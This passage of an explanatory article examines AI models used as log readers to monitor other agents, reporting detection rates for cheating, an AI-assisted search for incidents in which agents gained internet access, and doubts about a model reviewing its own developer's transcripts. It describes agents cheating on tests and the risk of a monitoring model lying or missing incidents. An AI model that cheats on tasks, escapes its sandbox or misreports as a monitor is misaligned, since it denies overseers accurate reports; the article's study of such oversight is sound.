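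Users have little control over this. From May to September 2025, an earlier order in the case required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. The public may eventually learn from a judgment or court filing how often ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles, but it will then be relying on experts paid by one side or the other, as the jury did in the Bitcoin Fog case.

### AI as a reader for everyone

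If AI can read a century's worth of transcripts in a few days, it might in principle do so for anyone. Researchers usually give a model all or part of a transcript and a description of the behaviour to look for. The model flags and explains examples, and people check some of them. METR (2025) used simple versions of this method to find cases of models cheating in its tests. The table gives results from three organisations.

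| Model and task | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, finding cheating in a programming agent's actions and reasoning (2025) | Caught 95% |
| GPT-4o, the same task without the reasoning | Caught 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, finding agents that considered alerting a human (2026) | Flagged 10, of which 3 to 6 were real |
| Claude, searching 481 million transcripts for serious break-ins (2026) | Found all four known cases and no others as serious |

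The first two results come from Baker and colleagues, the third from METR and the last from Anthropic. The GPT-4o figures are for kinds of cheating that the researchers had already identified, so they could count what the model missed. They aren't directly comparable with the GPT-5.6 Sol result, because nobody knows how many agents that model missed.

Anthropic's search replaced one from July, in which the company used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. The July search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff found the set only in August, while collecting transcripts requested by METR, an outside organization. For the second search, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring,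 but four cases are a small test.

A correct transcript can still support very different conclusions. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of tasks, in hours of human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR ignored those attempts, and over 270 if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measure. Even if an AI reader found every instance of cheating, whoever wrote its instructions would still have to decide how to score them.

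Cost may become less of an obstacle. If the price of the same quality of analysis fell tenfold in a year, reading the Hugging Face logs would cost about $40,000 instead of $400,000. A cheaper open model could already do a simpler analysis. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million tokens for GLM-5.3, so feeding it 1,300 transcripts of 3 million tokens each would cost about $5,500 before any output, which a newspaper could afford.

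But a lower price for the same ability may not be enough, because agents keep improving and the volume of logs is growing. METR (2026) found that how well one model detects another's misbehaviour depends on their relative strength. Even if last year's log-reading model now costs a tenth as much, it may be too weak for this year's agents.

AI agents that read logs also have trouble deciding what matters. METR reports that the agents analysing the Hugging Face logs often failed to highlight the most important findings and often wrote reports that were hard to understand. When the investigators asked one agent to look for anything interesting, it found some good examples of conflict between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up. Better instructions improved the results somewhat. The investigators could also ask OpenAI's researchers questions, so a newspaper with only the logs would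 probably catch fewer of these mistakes.

The AI models best able to read the logs also come from the companies under scrutiny. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, although it had been running about 5% of the agents involved. METR had already detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested the same way. The investigators did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have. Anthropic also relied on Claude to search Claude's transcripts, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment.

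A rival's model would have different biases, but OpenAI would be unlikely to want to send its transcripts to Anthropic. An open model could run on OpenAI's computers without that risk, though it might be less capable than the agents whose transcripts it was reading. Investigators could also test each model by hiding invented incidents among the real transcripts and counting how many it found, much as Sheshadri and colleagues did with planted behaviours. That would measure each model's accuracy before anyone relied on its conclusions, but the company holding the logs would have to agree to the test.
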